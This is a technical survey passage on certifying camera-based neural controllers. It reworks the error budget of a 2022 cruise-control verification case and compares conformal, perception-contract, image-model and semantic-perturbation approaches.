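For a distance error of size e, the worst-case deviations are 0.550 + 1.085e for the distance and 0.223 + 0.581e for the speed. The distance stays within its limit if e is at most 0.139, and the speed if e is at most 0.133. The true tolerance is therefore about 0.133, slightly below the reported 0.14. At 0.14, the worst-case deviations would be 0.702 and 0.304, both over their limits. Leaving out w_d and w_v raises the tolerance to 0.143, which may explain the reported figure.

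The discrepancy doesn't change the result for this network, but it would matter for a slightly worse one. A network with an error budget of 0.137 would pass the paper's test even though some permitted sequence of events takes the car over its speed limit. The violation would be only about 0.003, but a proof has to exclude it or explicitly allow for it.

### What the worst case looks like

The distance is smallest after the car ahead has driven at 0.6 for more than seven seconds and then abruptly slows to 0.2. The rear car has sped up to keep pace and needs time to slow down. During the last 7.3 seconds, the network also overestimates the distance by the full 0.1298 in every image. The distance reaches its minimum of about 0.51 after the car ahead has driven at the lower speed for about 5.5 seconds.

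If the car ahead held a speed of 0.2 and the network always overestimated by 0.1298, the distance would settle 0.604 below its target instead of 0.690. Changes in the speed of the car ahead account for the remaining 0.086. A real car can't drop from 0.6 to 0.2 within one step, so the proof covers some physically impossible behaviour. Limiting the acceleration of the car ahead could recover some of the safety margin, but it would make the model more complicated.

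The rear car's highest speed requires a different pattern, in which the error in the distance estimate changes sign. The car ahead drives at 0.6 throughout. The network first underestimates the distance for about seven seconds, so the rear car falls back. The network then overestimates the distance for the last 1.8 seconds, so the rear car accelerates to close a gap that seems even larger than it is.

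The word "always" in the paper's claim applies only to cars that start inside the invariant set. A car driving at 0.7, at a distance of 0.5 from the car ahead, meets both safety conditions. But if the car ahead is driving at 0.2, the distance falls to about 0.45 within one step, regardless of the network's output.

### How thin the margin is

The worst-case distance is within 1.4 percent of its limit, and the worst-case speed is within 0.6 percent. The table shows how much each assumption could change before the proof failed, if the others stayed fixed. These figures also come from the recalculated model.

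| Quantity | Value in the case study | Largest value for which the proof works |
|---|---|---|
| Certified ε | 0.0568 | 0.0596 |
| Accuracy error | 0.0730 | 0.0758 |
| Error in the car's own speed | 0 | 0.0012 |
| Model error in the distance, per step | 0.0005 | 0.00065 |
| Deviation of the speed ahead from 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2015 |

The proof would have failed if the certified ε had been 5 percent larger. The method overestimated ε by more than that on every network for which Wang and colleagues could compute the exact value. With a slightly looser bound, the car would have been just as safe, but the method could not have proved it. The margin also leaves almost no room for a larger δ. If the certified ε grew in proportion to δ, then at δ = 3/255 it would be 0.085 and the error budget would be 0.158, well above the tolerance by either calculation.

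The assumption about the speed sensor is the most fragile one in the table. The controller multiplies speed by 0.8582 and distance by 0.3617, so an error in speed has 2.4 times the effect of an equal error in distance. A speedometer error of just over a millimetre per second would use up the whole margin. The case study therefore proves safety for a car that measures its own speed exactly, and a real car would need a new calculation with a larger error budget.

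The car ahead accounts for 0.535 of the 0.690 in distance. If its speed stayed between 0.21 and 0.59 instead of 0.2 and 0.6, the tolerance would rise from 0.133 to 0.151, a larger gain than most improvements to the network would bring. A better controller could help even more. The steady offset of 0.474 exists only because the controller always targets a speed of 0.4. A connected vehicle could remove this offset by receiving the speed of the car ahead by radio and matching it.

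GROCET might also give a tighter certificate. It lowered the 2022 bounds by 6 to 7 percent for the digit network with the same number of layers of each type. A similar reduction here would lower ε to about 0.053 and roughly double the spare room in the error budget, but Wang and colleagues did not apply GROCET to the cruise controller. An error limit that varies with distance, as Waite and colleagues propose, might free more room if the network's errors are smaller in the states where the car can tolerate the least error.

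### Attacking the camera

Wang and colleagues also put the trained network in the simulated car and attacked its images with the Fast Gradient Sign Method. This method determines whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, then shifts all the values by δ in one step. They ran more than 1,000 minutes of simulation in total, or over 600,000 images.

| Largest change per pixel value | Distance error | Unsafe states |
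|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | always within ±0.14 | none |
| 5/255 | sometimes beyond ±0.14 | none |
| 10/255 | not reported | in about 17 percent of simulations |

The first row is consistent with the proof. It is weak evidence about the network, because the certificate already covers every perturbation of this size, including those this attack misses. It is a better test of the vehicle model, because the proof treats the vehicle as two linear equations while the simulator computes its motion from physics. If the car had left its limits at 2/255, that would have revealed a serious error in the equations or in the measured quantities. The check is not fully independent, though, since the limits on w_d and w_v came from the same simulator.

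The comparison with 0.14 is also less strict than it could have been, because the budget only allows errors up to 0.1298. An error of 0.135 would pass the reported check, yet it would show that one of the two parts of the budget was too small, most likely the measured one. The paper doesn't report how large the errors at 2/255 became.

The second row helps show how loose the certified bound could be. If the accuracy error stayed within 0.0730, an error above 0.14 means that the perturbation contributed more than 0.067. A change of five brightness steps can be split into three changes of at most two steps each, and each of these moves the output by at most the true ε for 2/255. The true ε must therefore be at least a third of 0.067, or about 0.022, so the certified value of 0.0568 is at most about 2.5 times as large. This is comparable to the ratios between the certified and attack bounds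 for the digit networks, and it suggests that the margin might be larger if the exact value were known.

The absence of unsafe states at 5/255 doesn't mean that the car is safe at that level. A single error above the tolerance doesn't cause an unsafe state, because the worst case needs a particular sequence of errors, lasting several seconds, that matches the movements of the car ahead. The attack makes each error as large as it can without planning a sequence, and the simulated car ahead changes its speed at random. If the error kept the same size and direction and the car ahead held a speed of 0.2, the error would have to exceed 0.226 for the distance to fall below 0.5. An attacker who could choose the timing would need a much smaller error.

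At 10/255, about 4 percent of the brightness range, the attack did cause unsafe states, even without such planning. The proof and the attacks leave safety undecided between about 2/255 and 10/255. A tighter certificate could raise the lower end, and an attack designed for the whole closed loop could lower the upper end.

### How far the result carries

The simulated camera's tiny images allow a small network. A road camera needs a larger one, for which the certified bound is likely to be much looser, and the case study can't tolerate even a 5 percent increase in ε. A bound that is useful for a larger network might therefore still be too loose for this controller, and the engineer would have to gain margin elsewhere, for example by changing the controller or the assumed behaviour of the car ahead.

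The linear model fits the simulated car well, with a measured mismatch of at most 0.0005 per step, but it leaves out much of what a road vehicle does. In the model, the car reaches the requested acceleration immediately and holds it for the whole step. There is no air resistance, whereas the 2020 cruise model included a drag term. These omissions matter little at half a walking pace, but at motorway speeds they would enlarge w_d and w_v or require a nonlinear model, for which the separate effects can no longer simply be added.

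The traffic is also simple. Two cars drive in one lane, and the network estimates the distance to the car ahead. No other car cuts in, the rear car never steers, and the car ahead never stops, because its speed is at least 0.2. Behind a stopped car, this controller would come to rest at a distance of about 0.25, half the permitted minimum, even if every estimate were exact. This doesn't invalidate the proof, which assumes the car ahead keeps moving, but it shows how much of ordinary driving the assumptions exclude.

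### Later versions

The 2022 paper won the best paper award at its conference, and in 2023 Wang and colleagues published a shorter version for an artificial intelligence audience. The shorter version repeats the cruise-control case with the same budget and the same tolerance of 0.14, and adds no experiments. It lists autonomous driving and smart building control as areas for future work.

Other groups have combined perception bounds with vehicle control in different ways. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) uses certified intervals for a network's predictions to describe the uncertainty in a vehicle's steering model, then applies a robust control method to design a controller for the whole interval. In the 2022 case, the controller was fixed before anyone computed the error it had to tolerate. Designing the controller after computing the bounds is attractive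 when the margin is as thin as it is here.

Two papers on camera-based cruise control come closer to the original task. In *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties*, Li, Tseng and colleagues (2024) estimated the distance to the car ahead with an ensemble of networks whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the estimate is. Their controller plans ahead under limits that it may break with a small, chosen probability. They tested it in a high-fidelity traffic simulator and on real traffic data, including situations unlike the training data. In *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024) added conformal prediction. Both systems were tested more realistically than the 2022 case, but their guarantees are only probabilistic.

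*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) addresses the part of the error budget that Wang and colleagues measured but did not certify. It certifies the error in the estimated position and angle of a known object, such as the sign that marks a slow vehicle. For that sign, the certificate adds a margin of 58 millimetres and 5.8 degrees to a base error. Of this margin, 50 millimetres and 5 degrees come from the spacing of the grid of positions that the method checks. In the metres used for the cruise-control case, the position margin would be 0.058, about as large as the certified ε of 0.0568. Keeping a certificate of this kind within the measured 0.0730 would therefore leave only about 0.02 for the base error.

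## Errors on clean images, which the bound does not limit

More than half of the error budget in the cruise-control case was measured rather than certified, and that part can't be left out. If the network were replaced with one that outputs 1.2 for every image, its certified ε would be 0 for any δ, which no useful network can match. But the distance term in the controller would always be zero, so the car would hold its target speed of 0.4 whatever happened ahead. Behind a car driving at 0.2, a gap of 1.2 would fall below the permitted 0.5 after 3.5 seconds, and the cars would collide after 6 seconds.

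The error budget rejects this network only because of its accuracy error. At the ends of the permitted range, 0.5 and 1.9, the network's output is off by 0.7, about five times what the controller tolerates. Robustness limits how much the output changes, but only the accuracy error c relates the output to the true distance.

### A limit taken from a dataset

Wang and colleagues set c to 0.0730, the largest error on their image dataset. Under the recalculated model from the previous section, their conclusion holds only if the error on unseen images exceeds this by no more than 0.0028. If some unseen images had an error of 0.09, the budget would rise to 0.147, above even the tolerance of 0.14 that Wang and colleagues reported. The worst-case deviation in distance would then be 0.709, over the limit of 0.7.

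A failed proof doesn't mean the car will crash, and a single bad image does little harm. In the same model, an error in one image changes the speed by only 0.036 times the size of the error. One image at the worst moment would have to exceed the budget by about 0.045 to push the speed over its limit, but an excess of 0.0028 is enough if it lasts for several seconds with the worst pattern of positive and negative errors. A network's errors tend to last because consecutive images look alike. If the network misjudges a van with an unusual rear, it will probably misjudge it in every image until the van turns off the road.

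Suppose the dataset held 100,000 images that the network had not trained on, drawn from the same source as the images on the road. The error on a new image would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100,001, so the chance that it is the largest would be about one in 100,000. At ten images a second, an error larger than any in the dataset would occur once every 2.8 hours on average. If the dataset includes training images, this calculation underestimates the frequency, because networks usually do better on images they have already seen.

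### Conformal limits for whole runs

Conformal prediction turns this ranking argument into a general method. It sorts N collected errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. A new error is at or below this limit with probability at least 1 − α. The method requires no model of the network or the camera and assumes only that the new error and the collected ones are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order.

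Images from one drive aren't exchangeable, since each resembles the one before. A safety proof also needs the limit to hold at every step of a run. Treating each step separately and dividing α among the steps is valid but wasteful. For 90 steps and α = 5 percent, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.056 percent, and the method gives no finite limit with fewer than 1,799 recorded runs.

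*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* ranks whole runs instead. For each region of the state space, it records the largest error each run produced while the vehicle was in that region. Separate runs are exchangeable, even though the images within a run are not. The chance that any region's limit fails is at most the sum of the regions' failure probabilities, so the 5 percent is divided among a handful of regions rather than 90 steps. If seven regions get equal shares and 1,500 runs all pass through a region, that region's limit is the tenth-largest of its recorded errors.

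A search algorithm uses a separate set of runs to place the region boundaries. It favours small limits early in the run, when errors have the most time to grow, and in states that the vehicle visits often. An ordinary reachability tool then treats the limits as if they were certain. This guarantees that, with probability at least 95 percent, a new run stays inside the computed sets throughout.

In the camera experiment, the simulated hill-climbing car is too weak to drive straight up and has to roll back first to gain momentum. A network estimates the car's position from a 400 by 600 pixel grey image. The researchers trained the network on sharp images with different contrasts but ran the car on blurred ones. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to place the boundaries, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 for testing.

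With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets totaled 4.36 over the run, compared with 5.51 for the best version of another method whose limits vary with time. With only two regions, the total was 9.85, larger than for any version of the other method, so the region-based method needs a fine enough division to do better. Across all the region-based variants, between 94.7 and 96.1 percent of the test runs stayed within their error limits, close to the guaranteed 95 percent. The seven-region proof took 256 hours and the other method's about 48, because a reachable set that straddles a boundary splits into branches that the tool must follow separately. On a small racing car that steers by laser scanner, the two methods performed about equally well.

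The statistical guarantee remained valid on blurred images, even though the network had not been trained on any, because the calibration and test runs were blurred in the same way. A change in conditions between calibration and use would void the guarantee. So would a new controller, because it would take the car to other states, where the camera would capture different views. The certified ε doesn't depend on these conditions, because it covers every image in the input domain regardless of how the car got there.

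A 95 percent guarantee also allows one run in twenty to leave the computed sets, though a run that leaves them may still be safe. Lowering this rate to one in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration runs, even with a single region.

### Perception contracts

A uniform error limit demands the same accuracy in every state. The simple car from the discussion of safety proofs shows how much the tolerable error actually varies. Its deviation from the target gap follows

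x(k+1) = 0.8·x(k) − 0.2·e(k) + w(k),

where e is the error in the distance estimate and w is at most 0.05 in size. The car has to stay within 1 metre of its target. It will do so at the next step as long as e lies between 4x − 4.75 and 4x + 4.75. On target, the estimate may be wrong by 4.75 metres in either direction. One metre too far back, it may be up to 8.75 metres too long but only 0.75 metres too short. The one limit that works in every state is the 0.75 metres found earlier, so a uniform budget throws away most of the room. (Errors of several metres would still make for a very jerky ride.)

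A perception contract specifies such state-dependent limits for the network. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M from each true state x to a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, together with an invariant set R. The contract is correct if every estimate in M(x) leads the controller to keep the car in R. The network conforms to it if its estimate always lies in M(x), for every state in R and every condition in a stated range. An engineer can prove correctness without any images. Conformance still depends on the network's errors on images, and in practice researchers test it on recorded pairs of true state and estimate. Miao and colleagues list earlier contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. For lane keeping, researchers established correctness by program analysis and supported conformance with data.

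A contract is hard to use on the road because M starts from the true state, which the car doesn't know. Miao and colleagues instead work backwards from each estimate. They compute the set of all states that could have produced it, pick the riskiest one in R, and pass that state to the controller. If the network conforms, the true state is in the set and is no riskier than the chosen one. The argument also depends on a measure of risk under which any control that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

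When the only danger is hitting the car ahead and the estimate is always within η, the method simply subtracts η from the estimate. Subtracting η is not enough in the 2022 cruise-control case, where falling too far back is also unsafe, because hard braking helps a car that is too close but harms one at the far limit. Steering has the same problem, since cars near the left and right edges of a lane are at equal risk but need opposite corrections.

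The experiment used the driving simulator CARLA, with three roads, six weather settings and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. One network detected the car ahead and another the lane markings, and a depth camera helped turn the detections into distances. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe, adding 2.8 percent to the journey time on average.

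In the 12 scenarios that the correction did not fix, the logs showed true states outside the set computed from the estimate. Miao and colleagues had learned the reversed map from 5,000 recorded pairs, using a network that outputs a range of states, and on new data the true state fell within that range only 91.2 percent of the time. The failures therefore came from the assumption about perception, not the reasoning about control. A contract can make the required accuracy much easier to reach, but someone still has to show that the network reaches it on images nobody has recorded.

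### A model in place of the camera

In the competition problem with generated pictures of a vehicle, a function turns each state into an image, so the true distance is known and a proof can cover accuracy. For a whole vehicle, the image model, the network, the controller and the car's equations would form a single function of a few numbers. Such a proof covers the network's error on clean images, so it needs no separate c.

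*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) verifies emergency braking in simulation. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image and another sets the brake. The paper divides the possible starting states into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the verifier searches for a crash by sampling and, if it finds none, tries to prove that the car always stops in time.

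Akinwande and colleagues use a small image model with 28,591 parameters, trained in half a minute on simulated camera frames. Its inputs are the state and the height of the sun, which can be anywhere from the horizon to directly overhead. The sun's height replaces the physically meaningless inputs of older image generators. The proof lets the sun jump to any height at every step, which is safe because it covers all the ways the real sun can move. They also ran their verifier on an older greyscale generator, where the previous best method had left 3,868 cells undecided.

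| Image model | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator, greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New model, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The verifier has reached only three of the undecided colour cells so far. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

Most of the crashes have little to do with perception. The paper's braking constants give a maximum deceleration of 7.93 metres per second squared, at which a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop. By this calculation, even full braking from the start would not prevent a crash in about 32 percent of the starting states, compared with the roughly 35 percent of cells that the verifier refuted.

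The more accurate network was harder to verify. In 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells for a convolutional network with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger network with attention layers and an error of 0.17 metres. An engineer who wants a proof with a fixed amount of compute may therefore have to accept a less accurate estimator.

The uncertainty is now in the image model rather than the network. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces, and their frames came from a simulator. Their colour model reproduces unseen frames more closely than a rival with 130 times as many parameters, but its root-mean-square error is still 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 30 of 255 brightness steps.

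Global robustness could in principle bridge this gap. If every real image lay within δ of a generated one at the same distance, the certified ε for that δ would limit how much the mismatch could change the estimate. But the largest pixel difference between two images is never smaller than their root-mean-square difference, so δ would have to be roughly 30/255 or more. That is about fifteen times the value in the cruise-control case, whose certificate could not accommodate even 3/255.

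*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* derives its image model from geometry instead of learning it from data. The method applies to a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign. Given the corners of the sign and the focal length of the camera, projection determines the black-and-white image of the sign from any camera pose (position and angle). The researchers train a network on such images to recover the pose and test it on a regular grid of poses.

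The limit between grid points comes from a chain of small steps. Let h be the grid spacing, so that any pose p has a grid pose p′ within h of it. If the image changes by at most L₁ per unit of pose and the network's answer by at most L₂ per unit of image, then the answers at p and p′ differ by at most L₁L₂h. At p′ the network is wrong by at most t, the largest error in the test, and p′ itself is up to h away from p. The total error is at most

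h(L₁L₂ + 1) + t.

The paper refines the formula in two ways. First, because pixels are coarse, slightly different poses can give identical images, so the formula includes the largest distance a between such poses alongside h. Second, corrupted pixels add at most L₂·n to the error, where n is the square root of the number of pixels that may flip. The term L₂·n is a global robustness bound, with the image change measured by Euclidean distance.

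One step of the argument fails as written because it needs a finite L₁, and none exists unless the image never changes. A pixel that can only be black or white jumps when the edge of the sign crosses it, however small the movement. Bounding the number m of pixels that can flip between neighbouring poses, and replacing L₁L₂h with L₂√m, would repair this step. Until someone does that, the paper's figures for the sign are best read as estimates. The value of a is also unproven, because it comes from sampled poses.

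The model matches the camera well for a simple object. In images of 640 by 480 pixels, the corners of the generated sign were within about 3 pixels of those in real photographs. The researchers used an event camera, which records changes in brightness, and averaged ten 100-millisecond frames before converting the result to black and white. If the frames don't overlap, each image takes a second to collect, ten times the control step of the cruise-control car. When other objects are in view, the method needs an extra filtering stage, which assumes that little of the background gets through. The method suits signs and road markings better than car following, because the rear of an arbitrary car isn't flat and its shape isn't known.

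### Fitted error limits inside the controller

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) fits an error limit to data and lets the controller plan around it. A large vision network pretrained on general photographs processes each image, and a small additional network compresses the result into a few numbers that should depend linearly on the state. A smooth curve b(x) is then fitted over the state space and should lie above all the remaining errors. The fit balances keeping the curve low against the number and size of the errors above it, so it can leave some errors uncovered by design.

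An optimizer then chooses the path and feedback gains together so that the reachable set under the limit b(x) avoids obstacles. Since b varies with the state, the optimizer can choose a longer path where visibility is better. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, the planned path went around an area that the camera could barely see. A controller that planned as if perception were perfect kept the car in that area longer and left more uncertainty about the car's position.

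A modest amount of data produces a fairly good curve. With 50 calibration points, b covered the error at 91.4 percent of 500 random test states, and with 500 points it covered 99 percent. Tripling the points to 1,500 brought no further gain, perhaps because a smooth curve can't easily follow the remaining errors.

In 750 simulated runs, the car violated a constraint in 12 (1.6 percent), compared with 6.5 percent for the controller that ignored uncertainty while planning. The paper's theorem rules out violations if its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption failed in each of those 12 runs, probably because of the 1 percent of states left uncovered. On a real wheeled robot in an office, all three runs stayed inside the planned sets. This is weak evidence, since a system that fails 60 percent of the time would still succeed in all three runs about one time in sixteen.

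### What each approach proves

| Approach | What follows | How certain | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in a dataset | The car stays in its invariant set | No probability given | No later image is worse than the worst recorded one |
| Conformal limits by region | A whole run stays in the computed sets | At least 95% of runs | New runs resemble the calibration runs and use the same controller |
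| Perception contract | The car stays in its invariant set | Certain if the network conforms; the learned version covered 91.2% of new data | Every estimate lies in the allowed set |
| Learned image model | The car stops in time from every proved cell | Certain for generated images | Generated images cover what the camera sees |
| Geometric camera model | The pose error has a fixed limit | Certain if the argument is repaired | Flat object of known shape, few corrupted pixels |
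| Fitted limit in the controller | The planned run respects its constraints | Certain if the limit holds; it held at 99% of test states | The fitted curve lies above every error |

### Measured accuracy with certified robustness

The 2022 case added a measured accuracy error to a certified perturbation error, and there is a good argument for combining the two. Errors on clean images come from traffic, lighting and the network's own tendencies, which don't change in response to the engineer's test, so we can learn something about the rest from a sample. An attacker chooses perturbations because they are bad, and we can't learn how bad they can get by sampling random disturbances. Attacks therefore call for proof, but measurement is at least a reasonable way to estimate everyday errors. Keeping the two separate also lets engineers use new road data to tighten c without a new certificate.

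The sum is no more reliable than its weaker term. If c fails in one run in twenty, the safety claim can fail in one run in twenty, and certifying ε does not change that. The certificate for ε is a proof, but calling the combined result a formal verification of the car would be misleading.

I think the objection is right about the label, but the work is still valuable, at least where attacks are a concern, because without the certificate no one could state a limit on the failure rate under attack.

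If sensor noise is the only concern, the mixture is hard to defend. One could instead record noisy images, measure the total error on each, and apply conformal prediction once. The sum in the 2022 budget assumes that the worst clean image and the worst perturbation occur together and push the error in the same direction, which will rarely happen with random noise. A single measured limit would usually be smaller and would have the same kind of guarantee that c already has.

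An attack can make c, the measured part of the sum, unreliable. Suppose the engineer obtains c from 2,000 undisturbed runs by conformal prediction. An attacker who shifts every estimate by up to ε changes where the car goes. The car may then spend its time at gaps that were rare in the calibration runs, where the network had little data and larger errors. The underlying clean images no longer come from the distribution that justified c, even though the perturbations stay within their certified limit.

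Calibrating with attacked runs helps only against the attacks that were anticipated. Sampling distances evenly over the invariant set is better, but the resulting limit is still an average over that sample, and an attacker can hold the car near the worst point in the set. To withstand this, c must be valid in every state the car can reach and for every scene it might see there. The camera models are meant to provide such a c, which a dataset can't do.

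## Which images and disturbances a bound covers

A certified ε depends on two sets, the input domain and the permitted disturbances. If the camera produces an image outside the domain, or a disturbance changes a pixel by more than δ, the certificate no longer applies.

### A box of pixel values

For the cruise-control network, Wang and colleagues gave each of the 3,456 pixel values a lower and an upper limit, and their domain was the box of all images within these limits. A box is convenient because the calculation starts from a range for each input, but it describes real images badly because each pixel can take any value in its range regardless of its neighbours. Suppose two photographs, one with the car ahead close and one with it far away, differ in 1,000 pixel values. A box that contains both also contains all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ images that take each of those values from one photograph or the other,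 and hardly any of these look like something a camera could take.

The extra images loosen the bound if they include the worst pair. In the toy network with δ = 0.1, the output changes most, by 0.2, where all three neurons are on. If the real inputs always had a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, the second hidden neuron would always be off and the output could change by at most 0.15. A certificate for the whole square would still have to allow a change of 0.2.

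One could in principle restrict the domain to meaningful images, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that this requires a formal description of such images, which generally does not exist.

A box can also be too small. The 2022 paper shows the two limits as pictures but doesn't explain how they were chosen. Suppose they were the smallest and largest values in the 100,000 training images. By the ranking argument from the previous section, the chance that a new image from the same source falls outside the limits for a given pixel value is at most 2 in 100,001. Over 3,456 values, the chance that at least one is outside could be as high as 6.9 percent. The real figure is probably much lower, because unusual values tend to occur together, but even one image in 10,000 would mean 3.6 images outside the box every hour. A new kind of scene, such as a white van in low sun, could put every image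 outside the box for minutes.

The disturbed image must also lie in the domain, so an engineer who sets the domain's limits from clean images has to widen them by δ on each side.

A bound over the full pixel range, from 0 to 255 for every value, covers every image the camera can produce. GROCET's bound without refinement is the same for every domain, so using the full range doesn't loosen it. The 2022 method and RaVeN partly account for each neuron's range, so a smaller box can tighten their bounds. SABRE's boxes around seed images exclude most images of static, but a car would need a box for every scene it might encounter.

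### Why night does not fit within δ

Two brightness steps are a reasonable limit for sensor noise and for attacks meant to be invisible. Weather and light change images much more. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that fog density and the height of the sun affected detecting and locating objects more than the other weather settings it varied. The models disagreed most in dense fog with a low sun.

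Raising δ to cover such conditions doesn't work. If a patch of sky has a brightness of 200 by day and 20 at night, δ has to be at least 180/255, which is 90 times the value in the cruise-control case. Scaling the certified ε of 0.0568 in proportion gives 5.1. The permitted distances range only from 0.5 to 1.9, so a bound above 1.4 is useless, and the scaled bound passes 1.4 when δ reaches about 49 brightness steps.

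A better algorithm would not solve this problem, because with a large enough δ, the difference between a near car and a far one counts as a disturbance that should not affect the estimate. Suppose the clean images of a car at distances 0.5 and 1.9 differ by at most 100 steps in any pixel. They are then a permitted pair at δ = 100/255. A network with an accuracy error of at most 0.0730 must give them estimates at least 1.4 − 2 × 0.0730 = 1.254 apart, so its true ε is at least 21 times what the controller can tolerate.

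Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, compare two altered copies of a handwritten digit. The brightened copy was 17.16 away from the original in the maximum norm, and the copy with random noise was 16.02 away. The brightened digit was clearly the same digit, but the noisy one was hard to classify. Any δ large enough to cover the brightened copy also covers the noisy one.

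Weather doesn't have to be included in δ, though. The full pixel range already contains every night image, so a certificate over that range also limits the error that two steps of noise can add at night. Night mainly changes the network's error on the undisturbed image, which is part of the accuracy error c, so an engineer can keep the same ε and determine c separately for night driving. The methods below can prove how far a network's output in bad conditions can differ from its output in good ones, which measuring c can't do.

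### Disturbances described by a few numbers

Changing the brightness of a photograph alters thousands of pixel values, but one number determines all the changes. A pixel with value x becomes μx + ν, where μ sets the contrast and ν the brightness. Kouvaros and Lomuscio added such transformations to the front of the network as extra layers and encoded everything as a MILP. Their method also handles shifting and scaling the image. They tested a small digit classifier on 100 images it classified correctly. Even when brightness and contrast could vary only slightly, they found just two images whose classification never changed.

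Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, made the idea work with ordinary verifiers. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and clipping a number t to this range equals max(t, 0) − max(t − 1, 0). The transformation can therefore be written as a small ReLU network and placed in front of the original one, which gives a combined network with one or two inputs instead of thousands.

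They compared this with translating each transformation into a range for every pixel. The table shows average results for a traffic-sign classifier with four layers of 256 neurons. The first three columns of numbers give the largest changes they could prove harmless, and the last gives the smallest change that altered the classifier's answer in a grid search.

| Change | Separate pixel ranges | One parameter | One parameter, split into intervals | Grid search |
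|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (scale of 0 to 6) | 0.015 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.010 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.0025 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The provable change in lightness grew by a factor of 133 with the same classifier, so almost all of the apparent weakness came from images that no change in lightness can produce.

Splitting takes little computation here because there is only one range to cut. Ten cuts give eleven easier problems, whereas cutting every pixel range of a camera image even once would give far too many to solve.

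Rotation is harder to cover. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a linear-relaxation verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every blend of them. A blend of a sign at two very different angles shows both at once, so a single pass can cover only a small range of angles. They therefore split the rotation into half-degree intervals, each with 100 subdivisions. For the traffic-sign classifier, this certified rotations of up to 31.5 degrees, close to the 33.4 degrees at which the search found a misclassification. For a small convolutional network on colour photographs, it certified 10.7 degrees, while the search found a misclassification at 30.8 degrees.

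All of these results apply to one photograph at a time. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) shows part of the reason. It models a brightness change with one extra input neuron that adds the same amount to every pixel, and this can be combined with pixel noise around the photograph. A contrast change multiplies each pixel value, and verifiers for linear operations can't multiply two unknowns, so either the photograph or the contrast has to be held fixed.

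### Images from a range of camera positions

Turning the camera slightly can change every pixel, so pixel-wise limits that cover such a turn would be too loose to be useful (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*). With a model of the scene, a verifier can instead compute which images the camera could take from a range of positions.

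Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, do this for scenes built from coloured triangles, as in computer graphics. For a small region of space, they compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take from any camera position in that region. The resulting interval image is a box like the one in the 2022 paper, but much narrower because it covers only one small region. The method guarantees that the box contains every image of the modelled scene taken from that region.

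The vehicles are a quadcopter that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a line, each with a network that outputs a direction such as left, straight or right. The verifier finds every direction the network could output on the interval image, moves the region accordingly and repeats. If a possible path hits an object, the verifier divides the region to check whether the collision is real.

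The tool proved 21 test cases safe and found a real collision in 7 others. An earlier method based on regions with identical images settled 15 of these 28 cases. Larger cases still take much longer to verify. In a model of a London district with 68,400 edges, proving a 10.5-metre flight safe took 82 hours, and five 25.5-metre routes in other scenes remained undecided after 20 hours. Only the vehicle moves in these scenes, and its camera always points in the same direction.

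An interval image doesn't capture how pixels vary together. Estornell and colleagues keep some of this information by bounding each pixel with a linear function of the state, such as the angle of a robot arm. They move each object in the scene separately and then reassemble the image. They tested this on three standard control exercises, including balancing a pole on a cart. The images in these exercises are much simpler than images of a road.

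Most real places have no exact triangle model. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes sets of images for Gaussian splat scenes, which represent a place by many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. A proof based on these images depends on how well the blobs match the place. Learned image generators have the same weakness. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses one trained on images with added motion blur and brightness changes.

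### A steering network between clear weather and night

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, apply the idea of a single parameter to driving. They work in the CARLA simulator with networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command, while the car holds a speed of 8.94 metres per second (20 mph). For each of many camera poses along a road, they render one image in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The disturbed images are the blends

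x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier has only one unknown, s, and bounds how far the steering can change from its value on the clear image. Ghalan and colleagues divide the range of s into 16 intervals and use the worst result. The blends lie on a straight line between two images, so they avoid the problem with rotations.

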